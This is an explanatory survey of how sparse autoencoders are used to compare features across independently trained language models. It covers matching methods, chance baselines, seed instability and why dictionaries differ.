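# Shared and unshared features in independently trained language models

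## What a feature is and how two models' features are compared

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute, break these activations into features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in Arabic" or "this token belongs to a citation". Two models trained from different random starting points, on different data or with different designs may still end up with many of the same features. Experiments are needed to find out how many features they share and what the rest are for.

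The idea that features recur across models is called the universality hypothesis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it for image models, claiming that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal, because it consisted of a couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors, found in several vision networks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) split the hypothesis in two. Strong universality holds that all models trained in similar ways acquire the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds only that common principles govern the solutions, and that each model implements them through a somewhat arbitrary choice of features. They tested this on small networks that learn to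 combine the elements of a mathematical group, a task simple enough for them to recover the whole learned algorithm. The networks consistently used one general method, which turns group elements into matrices and multiplies them. However, the type and number of matrix representations varied with the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. This result favours weak universality, though the networks were far simpler than a language model.

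People who supervise a model more capable than themselves cannot check its work by redoing it. Some hope to inspect its features instead, using labels and tests they developed on weaker models. Those labels cover only the features that the stronger model shares with the weaker ones, and the features that only the stronger model has could include those for the abilities that most need watching.

### Activations, directions and superposition

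A language model's activations at one layer and one token form a vector. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compared four small language models, three with vectors of 2,048 entries and one with vectors of 1,152. These vectors come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

In the usual picture, described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, the activation vector is roughly $f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$. This sum is linear in the strengths, but the strengths can depend on the text in arbitrarily complicated ways.

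Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and committed firmly to none. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it would count a blend of cat and car as a feature alongside cat and car. "Any property that humans understand" would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that nobody has described yet but that a protein-folding model might use. They leaned towards the third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. A worse problem for comparing models is that defining features as what networks reliably learn partly settles how many of them recur. The looser definition given at the start, a property that the model represents internally, leaves that question open.

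Neurons, the individual coordinates of some layers, usually don't correspond to single features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network given five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged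 as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, but the interference stays low when features are rare because they are seldom active together.

### The sparse autoencoder

Recovering the directions from such a tangle is the job of the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, its dictionary. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

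$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds an offset, which gives one number per dictionary entry. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of those numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number $f_i$ by its direction $d_i$ and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each pair of $f_i$ and $d_i$ is called a latent. The SAEs of Ognev and colleagues have 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at any one token.

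Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss, which Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write in its general form as

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many latents at once, often through the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty), and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The standard version uses a ReLU for $\sigma$, which sets negative values to zero, and relies on the penalty for further sparsity. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes the two rules common in recent public dictionaries. JumpReLU zeroes any activation below a threshold learned separately for each latent, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

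Two numbers usually describe how good a dictionary is. Explained variance is the fraction of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector and the sums run over tokens. Cross-entropy recovered measures behaviour instead. One swaps the reconstruction into the running model, lets the later layers carry on, and records the cross-entropy, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Ognev and colleagues place this figure between two others, the error of the untouched model and the error after replacing the activations by their average:

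$$\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{average}} - \text{CE}_{\text{reconstruction}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{average}} - \text{CE}_{\text{untouched}}}.$$

The two scores can differ a good deal. Across their four models, SAEs trained on one model at a time explained 83% of the variance on average and recovered 96% of the cross-entropy. The second figure can make a reconstruction seem better than it is, because replacing a layer's activations with their average does so much damage that almost any decent substitute scores well by comparison. For example, if the cross-entropy is 2.4 with the original activations, 10.0 with the averaged ones and 2.8 with the reconstructed ones, the score is 7.2/7.6, or 95%, even though the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token has dropped by a third.

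Good scores don't show that the latents are the model's own features, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports on SAEs whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values throughout training. They did only modestly worse on cross-entropy than fully trained SAEs, and a variant whose directions could move slightly from their random starting values matched the trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. A latent is best treated as an estimate of a feature. When two models are compared, their dictionaries can differ because the models differ or because the estimates are wrong.

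### Four senses of "shared"

If one latent in each of two dictionaries seems to detect legal language, the two latents could be "the same feature" in at least four ways, and they may match in some of these ways but not others.

Two features can be called the same if their decoder vectors point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. It makes sense only when both dictionaries describe the same model at the same location. Elhage and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment. If you multiply a model's word embeddings by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights applied to them by $M^{-1}$, the model's outputs stay the same but its features point in different directions. Nothing in training favours one of these coordinate systems over another, so separately trained models end up with coordinate systems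 that are rotated or otherwise transformed relative to each other. If the models differ in width, cosine similarity isn't defined.

Two latents can count as the same feature if they have **the same activation pattern**, meaning that they are active on the same inputs to similar degrees. Comparisons between separately trained models mostly rely on this criterion because it only requires running the models on the same text, not a shared coordinate system. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that activation pattern and direction are logically independent. Two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and identical activations, even when both SAEs reconstruct the model perfectly. The first case occurs when a dictionary uses two latents for one direction, one for legal text and one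 for everything else. The second can occur when two properties always appear together but the model writes them along different directions.

Two models' features can be counted as shared if their latents span **the same subspace, up to a linear map**, even if the individual latents don't correspond. In four dimensions, for example, one can choose two sets of perpendicular axes so that every axis in one set has a cosine of exactly 0.5, up to sign, with every axis in the other. A search for matching directions with cosines above 0.7 would find none, although both sets span the same space. Something similar happens in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that latents that don't reappear when the SAE is retrained still concentrate in lower-dimensional subspaces that do.

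Comparing features in this sense between two models requires a stitch, a linear map fitted to carry one model's activations onto the other's. Some invertible linear map exists between any two spaces of equal dimension, so the meaningful test is how well a single map does across a large amount of text it was not fitted on. Ognev and colleagues fitted such maps between the raw activations of their four models and explained on average 61% of the variance in the receiving model. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead paired latents by activation pattern, then compared the two sets of decoder vectors with measures that ignore rotation. One of these, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), finds the linear combinations of each set that correlate best with each other. Another, representational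 similarity analysis (RSA), checks whether latents that lie close together in one model have counterparts that lie close together in the other.

In the most demanding sense, two models share a feature when they perform **the same computation**, meaning that they produce the feature by the same steps and use it in the same way. This is also the hardest sense to measure. Olah and colleagues warned early on that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would correlate strongly even though they are quite different features. They argued that showing two circuits match would require finding analogous features over several layers, with the same structure of weights between them.

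A partial test that takes less compute is to remove each of two latents in turn and compare how the model's output changes. Suvorikova and colleagues define the causal similarity of two latents this way. When everything after the SAE's location is linear, causal similarity equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two latents' directions after the later layers have transformed them. Latents that are never active together therefore have a causal similarity of zero, even if their effects are alike.

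Comparing latents by their effects on the output can mislead too. Bricken and colleagues compared two small transformers and found a pair of latents whose activations had a correlation of 0.98 but whose direct effects on the vocabulary were negatively correlated. Both latents respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and both predict the full stop that comes next. Their effects differed only on thousands of tokens that were already implausible there. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, similarity in effects closely tracked similarity in activations. This gives some support for measuring only activations, but it comes from models one layer deep, in which a latent can affect little besides the output.

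There is more reason for doubt with deeper models. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters determine which of two numbers is larger. Models in the Qwen family all relied on a few localised attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. All of the models solve the task, so the same behaviour is weak evidence of the same mechanism. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* compares mechanisms directly in vision models by training sparse features across the layers of two networks at once. A few hundred shared features per pair were typically enough to reproduce 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both networks. There have been few comparisons of this kind for large language models so far, and most figures for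 them concern directions or activation patterns.

### Matching latents one to one

The latents of a dictionary have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling them gives an SAE that computes the same function with weights that look entirely different. So before counting what two dictionaries share, one has to decide which latent in one corresponds to which latent in the other.

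For two dictionaries trained on the same model, the most careful procedure computes the cosine between every latent of A and every latent of B. It then looks for the one-to-one assignment with the highest total. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds that optimum without trying every possibility. With three latents on each side the search is small enough to do by hand:

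| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Of the six possible assignments, the best pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for a total of 2.32. The second-best pairs latents with the same number and totals 1.85. Counting shared latents also requires a threshold for how close a pair must be. At 0.7, the value that Paulo and Belrose use, two of the three latents count as shared. At 0.6, all three do, even though the dictionaries have not changed.

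Song and colleagues avoid using a threshold by reporting the average cosine over the matched pairs, ignoring signs, which here is 0.77. But a dictionary whose matches are all mediocre can have the same average as one in which half the matches are perfect and half are unrelated. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares dictionaries from language models with and without some of their weights removed. It gives results at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, which is more informative than an average or a result at one threshold.

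Nearest-neighbour matching is simpler. It pairs each latent of A with the closest latent of B, even if that latent is already paired with another. In the table, this gives the same pairs as one-to-one assignment. But if the cosine between A2 and B3 were 0.55 instead of 0.65, A2 would be paired with B2, which is also paired with A3. At a threshold of 0.6, nearest-neighbour matching would still count three matches out of three, while one-to-one assignment would keep A2 paired with B3 and count two. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* requires for its main results that each latent be the other's nearest neighbour, which would also give two matches here. Paulo and Belrose found that the one-to-one and nearest-neighbour rules rarely disagree on real dictionaries, so the choice between them matters less than the threshold.

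### Matching by activation on common text

Between separately trained models the cosine is out, and researchers correlate activations instead. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, who compared two language models of different design, proceeded as follows. They ran both models on the same million tokens of text and recorded the value of every latent at every token, so that each latent became a list of a million numbers. They then computed the Pearson correlation between each latent of the first model and every latent of the second, at all layers, and kept the highest:

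$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{E[(v_i - \mu_i)(w_j - \mu_j)]}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j}.$$

Here $v_i$ and $w_j$ are the two lists, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations. The result depends on which model the matching starts from, because a latent's best match in the second model may correlate more strongly with a different latent in the first. The same procedure applied to raw neurons gave an average best correlation of only 0.29, which is much of the reason for using SAEs.

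After this step, Lan and colleagues discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, padding or spaces, keep only pairs that share some of the tokens that activate them most strongly, and drop cases where several latents were matched to the same partner. The first filter alone raised their similarity scores considerably. Such scores cover only the pairs that remain after filtering, so they don't measure how much of either dictionary is shared.

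Splitting is a subtler problem. One SAE may use a single latent for a feature that another SAE divides among several, each covering some of the contexts. Suvorikova and colleagues calculate that, in the ideal case, a piece carrying a fraction $p$ of the original latent's energy (its average squared activation) has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{p}$ with the original. Two equal pieces score 0.71 each, and three score 0.58 each. At a threshold of 0.7, a feature split into three equal pieces therefore looks unshared, although both dictionaries represent all of it. To address this, they use optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move one distribution of weight onto another. Each latent's weight is its share of its dictionary's energy, and that weight can be divided among several latents in the other dictionary. Rare, faint latents then count for little, whereas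 a plain count gives every latent equal weight.

### What chance alone would give

Taking the best match among many candidates raises every score. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, but the best match among 24,576 random directions, a common dictionary size, reaches about 0.15. Real activations raise chance scores further because they are unevenly spread and many latents respond to the same common words, so the score expected by chance has to be measured rather than derived.

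Wang and colleagues measured the similarity expected by chance by matching one model's latents against a random SAE with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. The average best correlation had less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.196, so only averages well above that are informative. Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairings many times and counted how often a random pairing did as well as the real one. Ognev and colleagues shuffled latents only among others of similar frequency. On one measure of how evenly four models use the same latents, where 4 is perfect balance, the real latents scored 3.88 and the shuffled ones 3.65, so a score near 4 is not enough to show that the models agree.

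Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model from different seeds disagree somewhat, and no comparison between models should be expected to show closer agreement than that. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran their procedure between two SAEs of one model, and between two models that differed only in their training seed, to get two ceilings for the comparison. If a pair of different models scores below the first ceiling, SAE instability alone doesn't explain the gap, and a score below the second means that the difference is larger than a change of training seed would produce.

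### Models that cut text differently

Correlating activations token by token requires both models to receive the same tokens, so Wang et al. and Lan et al. chose pairs of models that share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers. For example, one tokenizer may keep "1989" as a single token, while another may split it into "198" and "9".

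Ognev and colleagues align such models by growing a window of tokens in each until all the windows contain the same text. They then compare the activations at the last token of each window, because by then each model has read all of that text. On English web text, the windows matched immediately in 93% of cases, with one token per model. The few outright failures came from scripts such as Khmer and Lao and from very long strings of digits. The comparison still leaves out 7–9% of each model's tokens, including all but the last token of each longer window.

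Alignment also can't restore features that exist only because of how a tokenizer works. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds to digits in base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and predicts that the next token will not be a digit. They traced this to the tokenizer, which would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. Some tokenizers, including those of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, give every digit its own token, so models that use them have no such pattern to learn. The latent would count as unshared in a comparison with one of these models, but we would learn nothing from it about what either model can do.

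## How much a dictionary changes when only its own random seed changes

Researchers train several SAEs on one model, varying only the SAE seed, to measure how much the dictionaries differ because of SAE training alone.

### Two dictionaries of the same layer

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token on its own. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

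Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, first by their encoder vectors, which determine when each latent is active, and then by their decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents passed. This low figure is not just due to the choice of threshold, since the similarities formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of pairs with little in common. Paulo and Belrose call the latents without a counterpart orphans.

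They then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other dictionaries, only about 1% would have no match in any of them. Some latents must therefore reappear in almost every dictionary and others in almost none.

For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and an SAE with 131,000 latents, the shared fraction was 30%.

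To test whether the orphans are interpretable, Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each latent, then scored how well the explanation predicted which passages activate it. The average score was 0.72. Latents that recurred in more dictionaries scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, responds to characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who had only the second dictionary might conclude that Pythia 160M has no feature for those abbreviations, even though a different seed produces a latent for them.

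### How often each latent comes back

Gerasimov and colleagues measured reproducibility latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at any token. Every SAE trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. They took one SAE as the anchor and, for each of its latents, counted how many of the other $N = 95$ dictionaries contain a similar direction:

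$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ in the anchor, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$ in dictionary $k$. The term in the sum is 1 if the closest direction in dictionary $k$ has a cosine of at least 0.7 with $e_i^{(0)}$, and 0 otherwise. The result estimates the probability that latent $i$ would reappear in a newly trained SAE.

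The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By these definitions, 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% unstable.

These results seem to show less change between seeds than Paulo and Belrose's, and the gap is wider than the difference between 52% and 42%. A stable latent must appear in at least 91 of 95 other dictionaries, whereas a latent in Paulo and Belrose's 42% needs to appear in only one other. The figure comparable to their 42% is the average reappearance probability, 75%.

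The two experiments differ in their matching rule, their dictionary width and the activations they use. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors, which is a looser test than requiring the encoder and decoder to agree. They also let several latents share a partner, but this made almost no difference. Their dictionaries are half as wide as those of Paulo and Belrose, who found that narrower dictionaries overlap more.

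Width can't be the whole explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on layer 7 of a version of Pythia 160M with 32,768 latents, the same width Paulo and Belrose used. The model and depth were nearly the same too, yet 57% of the latents were stable and only 10% unstable. The main remaining differences are that Gerasimov and colleagues used a different matching rule and trained on the residual stream instead of the MLP output. The effect of the second difference varies between models. Paulo and Belrose found that MLP latents overlap more across seeds than residual-stream latents do in GPT-2, but not in Pythia. The 42% and 75% figures depend on the settings and matching rule, so a comparison between models needs its own baseline, measured the same way.

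### What the unstable latents respond to

In the GPT-2 dictionaries, unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable latents also tend to respond to simpler things, typically the substring "Tor" at the start of words or words that begin with "Div". Stable latents respond to things like reflexive pronouns, phrases such as "so as to", or words about uncertainty. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the explanations of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. Given a hundred labelled explanations as examples, GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable from their explanations alone in 88 of 100 new cases.

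To test how much the reconstruction depends on stable and unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each by setting their activations to zero. Because unstable latents are active less often, they removed four for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in average frequency. They then measured explained variance and GPT-2's next-token prediction loss when it ran on the reduced reconstruction. Removing $N$ stable latents worsened both measures much more than removing $4N$ unstable ones. The test measures what a latent adds while most of the dictionary is still in place, and doesn't establish what this implies for a model's abilities.

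However, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports almost the reverse for the highest-ranked latents. Of the 50 most important latents in a GPT-2 dictionary, 47 did not recur across training runs. The paper attributes this to the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Latents moderately aligned with that direction almost never recurred. When the component was removed from the SAE's input, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred, depending on the model, and the most important latents became the most reproducible.

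The two findings may be compatible. Gerasimov and colleagues drew their samples from about 1,600 unstable latents, and small samples could easily miss a few dozen exceptional ones. Large samples would include more of them, so some tension remains. In model comparisons, an important latent without a counterpart may be a by-product of one dominant direction. Removing that direction before training is an easy way to check.

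### Sparsity, width, depth and training length

The rule that keeps an SAE sparse has a large effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several rules on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
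| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$ at once. The older ReLU design is by far the most reproducible but reconstructs worst. Among TopK dictionaries, allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but makes the dictionary less reproducible. Better reproducibility doesn't always mean worse reconstruction, though. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has about a third as many unstable latents.

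Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with the L1 penalty than with TopK, and less at higher $k$. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but almost none were at $k = 256$, after a billion training tokens in each case.

Very small dictionaries are highly reproducible. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with 15 latents to sort a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning steps into types, and 93% of the latents matched across five seeds at a cosine similarity above 0.7. At ordinary widths, reproducibility varies less consistently with size. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

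The unstable share also varied with depth. In GPT-2, at the smallest width, it dropped from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest model in that comparison, it was at most about 4% at all three layers and all three widths. Gemma's stable share ranged from 48% to 68%, so even in the best case about a third of the latents did not reappear reliably.

Longer training reduces instability only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the number of training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion in their main set-up. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. If stopping too soon were the only cause of instability, the unstable share should have kept falling towards zero.

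### Good reconstruction comes before reproducible latents

An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its individual latents have settled. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They kept the number of optimisation steps fixed, so that only the amount of data varied, and matched latents using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B and a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that limits active latents across a whole batch of tokens. The baseline for cross-entropy recovered here sets the activations to zero.

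| Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Same partner, and both cosines at least 0.7 | Cross-entropy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 0.979 |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 0.985 |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 0.985 |

The reference SAE recovered 0.987, so even the smallest run was nearly as good by this measure. But only 2% of the smallest run's latents had a close match in the reference. Most of the rest were still related to it, since the encoder and decoder agreed on a partner for two thirds of all latents, but they pointed only roughly the same way, with an average decoder cosine of 0.45.

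The shared fraction depends heavily on the similarity threshold. For Qwen3-8B and the same type of SAE, trained on 50 million tokens, it was 73% at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. But lowering the threshold risks counting latents as shared when they respond to different things. In one pair with low similarity, the small-data latent responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

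The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues measures the effect of the data, not the seed. In two of the three example pairs they print, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs trained on this little data from different seeds could agree even less.

### When two runs ought to agree

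Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the disagreement should vanish. Suppose one SAE trains on $N$ activations and another on a random fixed fraction of them. As $N$ grows, the two end up with the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, if four conditions hold:

- Common objective: both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing and loss, and give the same weight to each kind of activation.
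- Statistical consistency: the average loss on each sample converges to the expected loss over all activations, for every setting of the SAE's weights at once.
- Optimisation consistency: training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- Identifiability: all SAEs with the lowest expected loss have the same directions up to order, and SAEs with clearly different directions have a clearly higher loss.

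The proof is short. Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected loss of an SAE with weights $\theta$, and $R^\star$ the lowest possible value. Let $a_N$ be the largest gap between sample loss and expected loss, and $\eta_N$ the amount by which training falls short of the best loss on the sample. The trained SAE $\hat\theta$ then satisfies

$$R(\hat\theta) \le R^\star + 2a_N + \eta_N.$$

The second condition makes $a_N$ go to zero and the third makes $\eta_N$ go to zero, so the trained SAE's loss approaches the minimum. The fourth condition implies that any dictionary whose directions are at least $\varepsilon$ away from the best ones has a loss at least a fixed amount $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ above the minimum. Eventually the trained SAE's loss is less than $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ above the minimum, so its directions must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best ones. The same holds for the other run, so the two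 runs' directions are close to each other.

An experimenter can arrange the first condition, and random sampling makes the second reasonable. Identifiability is the most doubtful condition. If different dictionaries reach the same lowest loss, $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ is zero and the argument fails, however much data there is. Optimisation consistency is also doubtful, because nothing guarantees that training reaches the minimum of a complicated loss.

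Song and colleagues are more hopeful about identifiability. They rely on the spark condition, which holds when no two different combinations of at most $k$ dictionary directions add up to the same vector. Under that condition, a classical result says that there is a set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ sparse combinations, where $F$ is the number of latents, for which all dictionaries that reproduce the set exactly with $k$ active latents are identical up to the order and scale of their directions. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards meeting these requirements. In a synthetic test with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU SAEs.

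Real SAEs are far from meeting the conditions of this guarantee. For 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, the formula gives about $10^{363}$ combinations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer may be enough, but real SAEs also don't reconstruct their inputs exactly. The TopK dictionaries of GPT-2 in the table above leave about a tenth of the variance unexplained. The SAE in the synthetic test also had the right number of latents and the right $k$. Nobody knows either value for a language model, which may be why TopK was more consistent than ReLU in the synthetic data but less reproducible in GPT-2.

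Song and colleagues report an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched TopK dictionaries on real activations and take this as evidence that high consistency is attainable. But the average would also be 0.80 if 70% of latents matched at 0.98 and the other 30% were orphans at 0.38.

### Why the dictionaries differ

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the SAE's nonconvex loss. It has many local minima, and the one that training settles into depends on the starting weights. This explains how two runs can learn different latents, but not why they differ so much. Paulo and Belrose remark that one might have expected the local minima to share more latents.

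A more specific explanation is that the activations do not determine a single set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues computed the effective rank of the unstable latents, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses. It was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. They also found that the main directions of one dictionary's unstable latents accounted for almost as much of another dictionary's unstable latents as the second dictionary's own main directions did.

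That near-equality is more informative than the amount captured, because the subspace is large and even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of any evenly spread set of vectors. The near-equality suggests that dictionaries trained with different seeds learn different latents from the same region of activation space.

A synthetic experiment shows that this mechanism can produce the observed pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, with eight active at a time. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other twenty were crowded into a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the crowded twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, but the subspace they spanned was much more similar across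 seeds than expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

Such crowding can arise naturally in real models because some concepts seem to occupy curves or surfaces instead of single directions. Researchers had previously found that the days of the week lay on a circle in activation space. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar curved arrangements for colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activations along such curves, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

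An SAE can describe such a shape in two ways. It can use a small fixed group of latents that spans the space containing the shape and whose activations vary together along it. Or it can tile the shape, with each latent covering its own stretch. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained did some of both. They needed many more latents than the shapes have dimensions, and the stretches these latents covered overlapped and were partly redundant. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others responded to the decade.

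There are many ways to tile a circle, and the loss may be the same for all of them. Two SAEs might each cover a plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, with one set rotated 60 degrees from the other. Both could reconstruct the plane perfectly, yet none of their latents would match at a threshold of 0.7. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom explains the instability others had reported. It also implies that, for such concepts, dictionaries should be compared by groups of latents rather than by individual latents.

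### Dictionary size changes the units

Even if the seed made no difference, a dictionary would still depend on the number of latents researchers chose. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied eight ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Dictionaries of the same size agreed well, as expected for ReLU SAEs, with 94% of latents matching at a threshold of 0.7, but dictionaries of different sizes disagreed.

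Some latents in the larger dictionaries carried information that the smaller ones lacked. When Leask and colleagues inserted latents one at a time from the SAE with 1,536 latents into the one with 768, those with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction. One such latent, for the phrase "make sure", has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary. On tokens where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52.

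Other latents in the larger dictionaries represented the same information as those in the smaller ones but divided it differently. Larger SAEs split broad latents into narrower ones, and they also combine latents. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square needs two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents can give each coloured shape its own, which lowers the sparsity penalty because only one latent has to be active.

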